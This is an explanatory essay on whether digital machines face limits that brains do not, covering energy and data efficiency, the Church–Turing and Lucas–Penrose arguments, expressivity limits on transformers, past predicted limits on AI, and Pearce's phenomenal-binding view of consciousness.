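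Hinton says AI researchers can learn from the brain's connections, which change on many timescales. Most artificial networks have only signals that change quickly and weights that change slowly. If someone unexpectedly says "cucumber", a listener will find it easier to recognize the word through heavy noise five minutes later. Hinton attributes this to temporary changes in the connections, which he calls fast weights. Digital computers could use fast weights too, but engineers mostly avoid them because computers save work by running many inputs through the same weights at once, which they can't do if each input changes the weights.

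### Energy and data

Hinton spent part of his last years at Google trying to run large language models on analog hardware. He told Sana that he had hoped to cut power use from about a megawatt to about the brain's 30 watts, a reduction of more than 30,000-fold, but that he never made it work.

Comparisons of energy use between computers and brains depend heavily on what people count. Computers drawing a megawatt can serve many users at once. In 2025 Google reported that a median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours. A 30-watt brain uses that much in about 29 seconds, so if a model answers in one such prompt a question that would take a person an hour, it uses less energy than the person's brain. Tasks in which a model reasons or acts for hours use far more energy than a median prompt.

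Training is where the brain's advantage is clearest. Meta reported that its largest Llama 3.1 model (2024) took 30.84 million hours of processor time on chips rated at 700 watts. The comparison with a brain that runs for twenty years is

model: 30.84 million hours × 0.7 kilowatts ≈ 21.6 million kilowatt-hours

brain: 175,000 hours × 0.03 kilowatts ≈ 5,300 kilowatt-hours.

The model used about 4,000 times as much energy, not counting cooling and other equipment. But its makers only have to train it once and can then copy it without limit, whereas every new brain has to learn from the beginning. With enough copies, the training energy per copy becomes small.

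*Recent Development in Analog Computation* (2015) estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per joule. At 30 watts, that makes 3 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, close to Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶. The paper concludes from the gap in efficiency between brains and digital computers that the two compute in fundamentally different ways. It also finds that analog circuits are preferable when low accuracy is enough, as in neural networks, which can tolerate imprecise weights.

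*Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that giving up copyable software saves substantial energy and makes hardware cheaper to build. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) raises the possibility of networks with trillions of connections that use only a few watts. But some of the energy saving may be possible without giving up copyable software. Digital computers use much of their energy moving weights between memory and processor. A chip that multiplies numbers where it stores them avoids this movement and can still hold copyable weights.

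People also need far less text. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt et al., 2023) estimates that a child is exposed to under 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which is more than 100,000 times as much, even allowing for tokens that are only parts of words. The comparison is uneven, because the model was also learning law, programming and many languages, while the child was also learning from sight and touch. The BabyLM Challenge made it fairer by asking teams to train models on no more than 100 million words. The winning approach beat some models trained on trillions of words on the challenge's language tests. This suggests that a digital machine can learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, but it doesn't show that the machine can learn everything a child learns from them.

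Hinton expects models to need less data. He told Sana that they will need less language once they can also see objects and pick them up. In Fortune (2026), he describes training that requires no new data, in which a model reasons from its beliefs to a conclusion, finds that the conclusion contradicts another of its beliefs, and corrects the inconsistency. He compares this with AlphaGo, the Go program that improved its quick judgments of a position by checking them against deeper analysis. That analysis is trustworthy because Go has exact rules. In most other subjects, a model may reach a false conclusion, and a contradiction doesn't show which belief is wrong.

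Brains may have to make the most of limited experience, and language models of limited connections. By Kurzweil's figures, a brain has 10¹⁴ connections, a hundred times as many as the trillion in Hinton's example of a language model. But it has only one lifetime of experience to learn from, so it benefits from learning a lot from each example. A language model has fewer connections and an enormous amount of text to learn from, so it helps to pack many facts into each weight, which Hinton thinks backpropagation does very well.

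### Biological computation

Hinton treats the brain's dependence on its own hardware mainly as a trade-off for low power use. The neuroscientists Milinkovic and Aru, in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, consider this dependence central to consciousness. *Biological computation* (Research in Estonia, 2026) presents their position as a third path between functionalism and biological naturalism, which holds that consciousness depends on the distinctive properties of living brains and bodies. Milinkovic and Aru accept that brains compute but argue that they do so differently from digital computers.

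Malinkovic and Aru begin with the brain's mixture of discrete and continuous processes. A neuron either fires or doesn't, much like a bit, while voltages rise and fall smoothly along its branches, electric fields spread through the tissue and chemicals diffuse through fluid. Closer to Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism* explains that, in their view, the brain's fluid material gives rise to these continuous computations.

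Milinkovic and Aru also claim that the brain's levels are inseparable. A programmer can ignore transistors because engineers designed them to affect a program only through their 0s and 1s. In the brain, molecules affect neurons, neurons affect networks, and network activity changes the molecules, so no level works as software that could run on something else. They attribute this to the brain's limited energy supply. Keeping levels separate, as digital transistors do, takes energy, and a brain that uses every level for computation can do more with the energy it has.

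SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) welcomes the term "biological computation" but suspects that Milinkovic and Aru, whose theory uses it, are looking for a magic ingredient. The post repeats neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's question of why consciousness should depend on biological computation when other things the body does, such as controlling movement, do not. Animals move using the same wet, continuous and energy-saving nervous systems, yet digital controllers can make robots walk. Milinkovic and Aru could answer that a controller only has to produce the right steps for a robot to walk, whereas consciousness may depend on how a system works inside. That answer protects their theory of consciousness, but it gives no reason to expect digital machines to lack an ability. NeuroLogica Blog (2025) doubts that empirical science alone can fully settle the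 question of consciousness.

Another objection to the point about energy is that a tight budget may explain why brains evolved certain features without showing that their function requires those features. Birds, for example, evolved hollow bones to save weight, but aircraft fly without them.

Digital computers may also be able to simulate continuous processes closely enough. Sixteen bits divide a range of 100 millivolts into steps of about 0.0015 millivolts. If the random noise in a neuron is larger than that, finer steps add no information that the neuron could reliably use. Small errors may still grow until the simulation behaves differently from the brain, but noise would also make two runs of the same brain diverge. Whether exact continuous quantities could let a physical system compute more than any digital machine is a question about the Church–Turing thesis.

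If the brain's levels are inseparable, simulating it could take far more computation. Kurzweil counts each signal in a connection as one calculation. If an accurate copy needed a million calculations to follow the chemistry of each signal, the total would rise from 2 × 10¹⁶ to 2 × 10²² calculations per second. By Kurzweil's method, that would delay affordable brain simulation without ruling it out.

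Milinkovic distinguishes consciousness from performance. He told The Brighter Side of News (*Scientists rethink consciousness in the age of intelligent machines*) that scaling up current AI improves its performance but doesn't change its structure, and that synthetic consciousness, if possible, will need new kinds of hardware. His theory therefore allows an unconscious digital system to match people at any task, unless some tasks require consciousness.

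### What each difference changes

If digital computers could compute something that brains can't, or the reverse, that would be a structural limit on one of them. Most of the physical differences between them affect only how efficiently, quickly or widely they can use an ability.

| Difference | Main effect | Does it change what the machine can compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Copyable or mortal weights | Copying, pooling and survival of knowledge | No |
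| Backpropagation or local learning rules | Speed and quality of learning | No, though it affects what a network learns in practice |
| Digital or analog arithmetic | Energy and precision | Not for tasks that tolerate noise |
| Fast weights | Learning during use | No; digital machines can have them at a higher cost |
| Continuous processes in the brain | Precision and cost of simulation | Only if exact continuous values matter |
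| Inseparable levels in the brain | Cost of simulation | Only if no digital machine can simulate some level |

Hinton argues that digital computers have an advantage over brains at abilities both can have. According to the abstract of his Bristol lecture, language models understand language "in much the same way as we do", and being digital gives them two huge advantages, immortality and shared learning.

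Differences in the time and energy that computers and brains need can still lead to different abilities in practice. Nobody lives long enough to read all the text used to train a language model, so no individual will match its range of knowledge. Conversely, a small drone may have only a few watts for all its computing, while a crow can learn its way around a city on less. These gaps depend on how much time and energy are available, and better chips or learning methods could narrow them.

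Hinton's distinction also isn't between living and artificial things. An analog silicon chip that learned to use its own physical quirks would be as mortal as a brain, and its engineers would have to teach its successor from scratch.

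## Claims that digital machines cannot do something in principle

Arguments about whether a brain could do something that no digital computer can do, however long the computer runs, usually start from the Church–Turing thesis, which the logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward separately in 1936. Turing described an idealized machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a finite table of rules. According to the thesis, such a machine can carry out any calculation a person could do with pencil and paper by following fixed rules. Any ordinary digital computer can do the same until it runs out of memory.

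### Simulating a brain

Turing's argument for the thesis was about a human clerk, who can see only a limited number of symbols at once and has a limited number of relevant states of mind. It doesn't cover physical objects in general, and a brain's chemistry may not work like a clerk's rules. The thesis therefore doesn't prove that a computer could simulate a brain, although people often cite it as proof. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* explains this mistake and quotes the philosopher John Searle making it.

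The Deutsch–Wolfram thesis, as the encyclopedia calls it, holds that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. If true, this claim about physics would settle whether there is something digital machines cannot do in principle. David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each stated a version of it in 1985. Deutsch saw that the simulation could not always be perfect, because a continuous quantity can take infinitely many values and a Turing machine has only separate states.

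If the thesis is true, a computer can simulate a brain to any desired accuracy, because a brain is a finite physical system. A simulation connected to a body and given the signals that the senses would send will behave as a person might, so digital machines can in principle produce any human behavior.

Simulating a brain could still take too much computation to be practical. A simulation that ran a million times slower than a brain would need almost twelve days for each second of thought, too slow for tasks such as catching a ball. So far researchers have simulated a fruit fly's brain only in simplified form. The hardest brain to simulate would be one that depended on quantum states spread over many particles, as some theories of phenomenal binding (the joining of separate features into one experience) propose. An exact description of 300 interacting two-state particles can take 2³⁰⁰ numbers,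 or about 10⁹⁰, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. This might be impractical for an ordinary digital computer but not for a quantum one.

The argument can fail in principle only if the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis is false, which is an open question. The encyclopedia collects possible counterexamples. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that waves obeying a familiar equation can evolve from computable starting conditions into behavior that no Turing machine can approximate, but nobody knows whether those starting conditions are physically possible. István Németi and his colleagues designed a computer that could use the way gravity slows time to determine whether any given program will ever stop, which no ordinary program can do. They think people might even build it one day.

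Toby Cubitt and his colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every material in a certain class of mathematical models, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. Cubitt admits that the models are somewhat artificial. A computer might also be able to simulate such a material step by step, even though no algorithm can answer the question for all of them.

An uncomputable process in nature would give people an ability that computers lack only if the brain contained the process and used it. *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis* proposes a similar test, that a finite observer must be able to use the process to obtain the values of a function, and finds that nobody has shown that any proposed counterexample passes. Randomness shows why the test is sensible. If some neurons fire truly at random, no Turing machine can predict the sequence, but a computer with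 a random number generator gets the same benefit from unpredictability.

Nothing yet known about the brain points to a process that no digital machine could compute. *Computation and the Brain* observes that brains seem to run on cause and effect and so appear to be "in some formal sense, equivalent to a Turing machine". This judgment rests on present evidence, and a discovery in physics or neuroscience could overturn it.

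### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In *Minds, machines and Gödel* (1961), the philosopher J. R. Lucas thought that logic could settle the question without physics. He relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel had proved thirty years earlier. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a machine can apply to prove statements, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. For any such system F that can do simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that amounts to "F cannot prove G". If F proved G, G would be false, and Gödel showed that F would then be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it can't prove G, and G is true.

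Lucas's argument has four steps:

1. Every machine is a concrete version of a formal system, so it can produce as true only what the system can prove.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it can't produce its own G as true.
3. A person can see that G is true.
4. No machine is therefore an adequate model of the mind.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, if Lucas is right, no one could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people, even in principle.

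Most critics attack step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, G is true, and F itself can prove this conditional statement. To assert G, a person must also know that F is consistent. People can sometimes prove this for a simple system by using stronger principles, but another machine could be given the same principles. Lucas needs people to know that the system that supposedly captures all of their own mathematical reasoning is consistent, and they cannot show this. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, spent years building a system for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902.

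People also seem to face true statements that they cannot consistently assert. In 1962, C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts it.

The physicist Roger Penrose later gave a version in which nobody has to know which system they are. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of it, which runs roughly as follows:

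1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my reasoning, and consider what I can know on that assumption.
2. I know that I am sound, meaning that I never prove anything false. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F.
3. I therefore know that the Gödel statement of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ can't prove that statement.
5. But F′ was supposed to include everything I can know on this assumption. The assumption is therefore false, and F doesn't capture my reasoning.

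A contradiction shows that at least one premise is false, but not which one. Penrose blames the assumption that he is F, while his critics blame the claim that he knows himself to be sound. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) lists Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman among those who worried that such arguments assume people are infallible. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, presents theorems implying that Lucas's own position is inconsistent. He also points out that Gödel didn't think his theorems alone refuted the idea that the mind is a machine. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded only that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve.

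Step 1 of Lucas's argument is doubtful too, at least for today's AI. A language model runs on a chip that follows exact rules, but its sentences are not theorems of those rules, and some are false. Gödel's theorem restricts a machine that asserts only what it can prove from fixed axioms. A machine that guesses, makes mistakes and corrects them can assert G, just as a person can, with the same risk of being wrong.

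Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that Penrose accepts that thinking may be some kind of computation, but not one that a Turing machine can match. Even if his argument worked, Penrose would still have to find the uncomputable physical process in the brain that it implies.

### What transformers cannot do in one pass

Theorists have proved limits on one kind of digital system, the transformer. Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's list with information from other tokens, giving more weight to the most relevant ones.

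*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what transformers can compute and compares them to circuits, which are networks of simple gates. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of them are. A circuit's depth is the number of gates in its longest chain, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve without getting deeper as the input gets longer, using a number of gates that grows only polynomially (for example, as n³ for an input of length n).

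A transformer that answers in a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. To prove this, theorists replace each operation in a layer with a small circuit and join the circuits together. The number of layers is fixed, so the depth of the whole circuit is fixed too. The proof applies to models that store numbers with about log n bits of precision for a text of n tokens, or about 20 bits for a million tokens.

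Suppose five cups stand in a row, and a text lists a thousand swaps. A person can find the final order by making the swaps one at a time. A transformer has to reach the answer in perhaps a hundred layers, however long the list. Most theorists believe that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can't solve this problem for lists of every length, but they haven't proved it. As far as anyone has shown, TC⁰, the class of problems that such circuits can solve, could contain every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

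*Let Me Think!* (2025) gives the similar example of deciding whether two points in a network are connected. Each round of computation can double the length of the paths found so far by joining them together, so ten rounds cover paths of about a thousand links and twenty cover about a million. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer can solve the problem if its depth grows at this logarithmic rate. Making each layer wider doesn't help in practice, because the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial.

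The simpler remedy is to let the model write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. After each swap it writes the new order of the cups, then reads that order back to make the next swap. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that the depth of the model no longer limits the number of successive computations, because every written step adds another. How much power the steps add depends on how many there are:

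| Steps written for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | At most what a Turing machine can do in about n² steps |
| Any polynomial number | Exactly what a Turing machine can do in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

These results assume slightly different forms of attention, but the proofs share an idea. The transformer uses its own output as the Turing machine's tape. To find the symbol on the current square, the transformer adds up the machine's past movements to work out the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads what was written then. Kolaitis and Sengupta trace the idea partly to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), which cautions that although a result of this kind shows that some setting of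 the weights would solve a problem, training may never find that setting.

Tools also remove the limit. A model that can write and run a short program can have the program track the cups, so the number of layers no longer matters. Real models have a limited context window (the amount of text they can take in at once), so none of them is literally a Turing machine. But people aren't either, because they have small working memories and a finite supply of paper.

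Brains also do poorly on long sequences when they have little time. A neuron takes several milliseconds to respond, so a brain can perform only about a hundred steps in succession in half a second. This doesn't mean that neurons can't follow a thousand swaps when given more time. The limit on transformers likewise applies to one architecture used in one way, and other programs running on the same chips don't have it.

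### Whether learning human behavior is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that a machine has no feasible way to learn human thinking, even if it might be able to represent it. They grant that thinking is computation, so an algorithm for it exists. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any present or future method of machine learning. They argue that even she can't find a humanlike algorithm in a realistic amount of time.

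The standard they set for her is low. Her algorithm must be no longer than some chosen length, and with a reasonable probability it must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation, A(s) is what the algorithm does in it, B is the set of all possible behaviors, and B_s is the set of behaviors that people might show in s. The fraction is therefore the chance that a guess succeeds. If 5 of 100 behaviors are humanlike, guessing succeeds 5 percent of the time. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n, the length of the situation's description, grows, but only at a polynomial rate. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², the algorithm would need to succeed only 5.01 percent of the time.

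The proof uses another problem, which is known to be hard. Given examples of inputs and outputs, the task is to tell whether a short, fast program predicts every output correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Ingenia had a method that always worked, it would solve this problem, because one could run it on the examples and check whether the program it found beat guessing. But the problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast solution would also give fast solutions to thousands of problems in scheduling, routing and logic. Most computer scientists believe those problems have no fast solutions, and if they are right, Ingenia has no such method.

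From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that current systems are at best "decoys".

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof is wrong about which examples the method must handle. Ingenia only needs a method that works on human behavior, but the proof assumes one that works on any examples a fast program could generate. These include the outputs of cryptographic hash functions, which computer scientists design to be unpredictable. Human behavior is much more regular. For instance, records of people's chess games contain almost no illegal moves. The proof therefore shows that some things are too hard to learn, which researchers already knew, but not that human behavior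 is one of them.

Guerzhoy applies the same proof to photographs instead of human behavior. It would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to label the images in ImageNet, a large collection that neural networks have classified well since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

A defender could answer that people can compute a hash function by hand, so human behavior does include unlearnable examples. Guerzhoy replies that people do such calculations on paper, and learning becomes easier if the data include what they write along the way. If the data also include the program for the function, little is left to learn.

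His criticism is convincing, but, as he acknowledges, it doesn't show that learning human behavior is feasible. Proving it either way would require a precise definition of "humanlike" and an account of the learning method's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. Convolutional networks, for example, learn images easily because their structure suits images.

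In his 2026 taxonomy, Guerzhoy also argues from evolution that if no physical process could feasibly produce beings that use language as people do, the existence of people would be an exponentially unlikely accident. This argument is less convincing against van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution never had to reproduce a given pattern of behavior from samples. That task could be infeasible even though evolution produced people.

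An analog chip, or a brain in a jar, would face the same difficulty if it had to learn arbitrary patterns from the same samples, so the argument has little to do with digital hardware. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that a digital computer could in principle think as people do, which Lucas and Penrose deny.

### The record of predicted limits

Guerzhoy's taxonomy sorts arguments against language models by the proposed obstacle: human-level language is uncomputable, computing it takes too long, models can't learn it from a feasible amount of data, models can't represent it, or language isn't computation at all. He finds that a surprising number of these arguments are really about learning, even when they sound more absolute. Several well-known claims are old enough to check.

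#### Chess

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote that no program could play even amateur chess. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking four moves ahead means considering 1.5 million sequences, and looking eight ahead means more than 2 trillion. Dreyfus argued that good players avoid searching all these sequences by seeing at once which part of the board matters, and he doubted that programs could do the same.

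In 1967 Dreyfus lost to Mac Hack, an MIT chess program. Thirty years later, Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus said that he had been describing the programs of his day and had never claimed that computers couldn't play chess. The limit he described depended on how programs were built. His account of skill held up better than his doubts about machines. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) used a neural network to judge which moves to examine, and it beat a leading conventional program while examining about a thousandth as many positions.

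#### Common sense

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that everyday understanding depends on skills and on having a body, and that nobody could write it down as facts and rules. The Cyc project began trying to do this in 1984. Its staff entered millions of rules by hand, but this did not give a computer the common sense of a child.

Hector Levesque later proposed a test of common sense that asks what "it" means in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". By 2019, language models were answering more than 90 percent of these questions correctly. They had learned from text and nobody had given them rules, so Dreyfus was right about rules but too pessimistic about what digital computers could do without them. Digital computers' earlier inability to answer such questions was not a limit in principle, although some of the test's designers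 denied that passing it proved common sense. It is less clear whether a machine needs a body for the practical skills that Dreyfus had in mind.

#### The reversal curse

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that language models trained on a fact in one direction often can't use it in the other. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often failed to name Pfeiffer's son. Across many such questions about celebrities, it identified the parent 79 percent of the time and the child 33 percent. The researchers also trained smaller models on invented facts, such as who composed a fictional piece of music. The models could complete the sentence in its original order but did no better than chance when asked who had composed the piece.

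The failure comes largely from how the models learn. They are trained to predict the next word, so training on "A is B" makes them better at producing B from A but does little to help them produce A from B. A model can easily reverse the sentence when it appears in the prompt. Researchers at Meta reduced the problem in 2024 by also training on text in reverse order, and a 2025 language model called LLaDA, which fills in missing words anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one, reversed lines of poetry better than GPT-4o did. The limit therefore depends on how a model is trained, though ordinary next-word training still tends to produce it. People have a mild form of it too, and find the alphabet harder to recite backwards than forwards.

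#### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* in June 2025. They gave puzzles to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks. The models did well on small stacks, but by about ten disks their accuracy had fallen to almost zero. Near that point they also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the solution method didn't help. Many commentators took these results as proof that the models don't reason.

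Alex Lawsen soon replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with an AI model and later described as partly a joke. He pointed out that some versions of another puzzle, about crossing a river, had no solution, and that the Apple team had counted these as failures. He also argued that the models ran out of space to write their answers. The first objection is sound, but the second explains only part of the result. At ten tokens a move, fifteen disks need about 330,000 tokens, far more than the models' limit of 64,000, but ten disks need only about 10,000. A Spanish team repeated the experiment with solvable river puzzles and smaller steps. The models solved puzzles with more than a hundred pairs of passengers but still had trouble with about eight disks.

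A small error rate can account for much of such a collapse. A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time completes 127 moves without a mistake in 88 percent of attempts, 1,023 moves in 36 percent and 32,767 moves practically never. In November 2025, researchers at Cognizant told a language model the method, asked it for one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. Their system solved the twenty-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. So outside organization can overcome the limit, and a model that can run code needs only a few lines to print the moves. The Apple team had still found that those models were unreliable at long tasks when working alone.

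#### Learning about the world from text

In a podcast in January 2022, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said that a model trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves the object lying on it, however powerful the model became. He thought that no text explains this. Within about a year, chatbots trained on text were correctly saying that the object would move.

LeCun's broader claim has not been refuted. In a 2022 paper he argued that human-level intelligence needs a world model, an internal model of how the world behaves that lets a system predict the results of its actions. Guerzhoy interprets this as a claim about whether a neural network can learn such a model from text, since a large enough network could represent one. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, September 2026) reports that LeCun still considers large language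 models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He may be right, since even the best models have not clearly reached human level in everything. But the alternative he proposes is another neural network on digital hardware, so he too thinks digital machines could overcome the limit.

### How the cases are selected

Many predicted limits on machines have fallen, but this doesn't show that all of them will. The record looks more one-sided than it is, because a single success refutes the claim that no machine will ever do something, while no number of failures can prove it. Suppose there are twenty such claims, fifteen about contingent limits and five about structural ones, and that after some years engineers have overcome twelve of the contingent limits. All twelve of the settled claims were wrong, even though a quarter of the original twenty were correct.

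The record of these claims is also skewed because people remember Dreyfus losing at chess, which makes a good story, and forget doubts that turned out to be justified. Once researchers report that models can't do something, developers can train models to do it, and test makers look for new weaknesses, as they did with successive versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles. Better results on the published examples may then be weak evidence of progress in the wider ability they were meant to test.

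Optimists have a poor record too. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Good expected machines to match people by 1978. Anyone who looked only at failed predictions like these could conclude that machines always fall short of expectations.

Dreyfus on common sense and LeCun on the table both started with something that machines of their time couldn't do, gave a plausible explanation, and concluded that further improvements of the same general kind wouldn't fix it. Such explanations often identified a real weakness in a particular method, but they couldn't rule out success with an untried method or with the same method at a larger scale. A reported failure is therefore weak evidence of a structural limit unless a proof comes with it, and a proof covers only the machines that satisfy its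 assumptions.

None of these cases compares a digital machine with a non-digital one, so even a failure lasting decades wouldn't by itself show that silicon was the cause.

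## Whether consciousness gives brains abilities that digital machines lack

David Pearce gives the fullest statement of the view that digital and biological intelligence differ in kind. He argues that brains have unified experiences, that digital computers can't have them, and that these experiences let brains do and know things that computers never will. Many people would instead say that whether a computer feels anything has no bearing on its abilities, and that it might do everything a person does while feeling nothing.

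### From unified experience to quantum states

A spectator at a football match can see 22 players at once. Separate groups of neurons process edges, colors and movement, yet the spectator sees whole players moving on one pitch. Pearce gives this example of phenomenal binding to the philosopher Magnus Vinding in the interview *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience* (Vinding and Pearce, 2021). Vinding condenses Pearce's argument into four steps, and Pearce accepts the summary:

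1. A person's experience at any moment is unified.
2. The mind is something physical, not an extra thing on top of the physical world.
3. Some physical state must therefore have the same unity.
4. Only a quantum coherent state has it.

In quantum physics, a particle can be in a superposition, a single state that combines alternatives such as spinning up and spinning down. Many particles can share one superposition, which can't always be broken down into a separate state for each particle. The superposition is coherent as long as its alternatives stay in step with one another. Digital computers, by contrast, work only because each bit is a definite 0 or 1, whatever the others are.

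Pearce is willing to suppose that every bit has a tiny experience of its own, like a pixel of color. But he thinks running a program wouldn't combine these experiences into one, however fast or complex the program was. He thinks the same of artificial neural networks, however well trained, and calls such a machine a "micro-experiential zombie". Vinding adds the example of a computer made of lighthouses that exchange signals across hundreds of kilometers, and finds it hard to believe that it could have one mind.

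Neurons seem to be in the same position, since narrow gaps separate them and they pass signals to one another, and Pearce accepts this. Neurons that fire at the same moment are still separate, so he thinks synchrony only restates the problem. He concludes that when someone sees a cat, the neurons that register its edges, color and movement must briefly share a superposition. In dreamless sleep they don't, and the brain is then only a collection of separate neurons. Pearce stresses that this is a conjecture.

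Functionalists would dispute the third step. They can say that an experience is unified if information about a player's color, position and speed is available together to guide the same actions and reports. Separate parts can achieve that, much as separate cars make up one traffic jam. Pearce would answer that a traffic jam is one thing only to someone who describes it that way, while an experience is unified whether or not anybody describes it. They disagree about whether the unity of experience is more than information being used together, and neither side has a proof.

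### What binding is for

Pearce thinks binding evolved because it is useful, since somebody who couldn't see several lions as several moving animals would soon be eaten. In *Extending The Hedonistic Imperative Beyond Biology* (Pearce, 2026), he calls binding "the computational superpower of animal nervous systems" and cites rare disorders as evidence. People with simultanagnosia can't see more than one object at once. People with akinetopsia can't see motion, and those with integrative agnosia have trouble combining an object's features into a whole.

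These disorders show that combining information is useful, but they don't show that experience does the combining, because brain damage disrupts both the experience and the processing. To separate their effects, researchers would need a patient whose experience was fragmented but whose processing was normal, and nobody has found one.

Pearce also appeals to Moravec's paradox, the observation that logic is easy for computers and movement is hard, whereas animals mastered movement hundreds of millions of years before any of them did logic. He notes that a bumblebee far outperforms the four-legged robot Alpha Dog in open country. The paradox is real, but it has other possible explanations, such as evolution's long head start. Driverless taxis now track many cars, cyclists and pedestrians at once using ordinary digital chips. Pearce calls such methods workarounds, but if they succeed at a task,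 that task doesn't require phenomenal binding.

His best argument that consciousness does something is that people talk about it. If experience had no physical effects, it couldn't cause anyone to write about pain or the color red. This is persuasive, but it doesn't show that only consciousness could produce the abilities it gives brains. A timepiece, for example, can keep time with either a quartz crystal or a pendulum. Language models also discuss consciousness, but that isn't informative because they learned to do so from human writing.

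### Full-spectrum superintelligence

Pearce uses *full-spectrum superintelligence* to mean mastery of both the formal and the subjective sides of mind, which he sums up as Turing plus Shulgin. Alexander Shulgin was a chemist who created psychedelic drugs and tested them on himself, and Pearce regards this kind of experiment as research into a part of nature that digital machines can't reach. He argues that no algorithm could give an understanding of feeling to a system that has never felt anything. He thinks calling such a system generally intelligent would be like calling someone intelligent who could never grasp basic arithmetic.

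Pleasure and pain matter most to Pearce. A programmer can give a machine a table of values in which being boiled in oil scores minus a million, and the machine will then avoid it. But Pearce thinks that the number doesn't capture why agony is bad, and that the machine can't learn why.

In *Full-Spectrum Superintelligence*, Pearce expects digital superintelligence to be combined with brain implants and genetically rewritten biological minds. Computers would supply calculation and formal knowledge, while people would supply experience, including billions of kinds that nobody has had yet. He accepts that engineers will soon build "quasi-superintelligences" and denies only that these will be minds.

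*The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) contrasts the growth of computing power with digital sentience, which Pearce says has made "no progress whatsoever" since the ENIAC computer of 1946. But his claim isn't based on measurement, because no instrument can detect sentience in a machine. Someone who thinks complex software can be conscious would reach a different conclusion from the same facts.

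Pearce's standard for general intelligence also rules out people as they are now. Nobody knows what it is like to find a moth by echolocation, and he agrees that people are ignorant of most possible experiences. He can answer that people could change their brains and find out, whereas a digital computer couldn't. But that answer depends on his claim about binding, so his definition of intelligence doesn't independently support that claim.

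### Boundaries, wires and water pipes

The Qualia Research Institute (QRI), a group that studies consciousness, shares Pearce's doubts about digital computers but offers a different physical explanation. Andrés Gómez-Emilsson of QRI and Chris Percy base it on the brain's electromagnetic field. A field is already continuous, so they don't have to explain what joins it together. But if one field runs through everything, something must separate one person's experience from another's. They call this the boundary problem.

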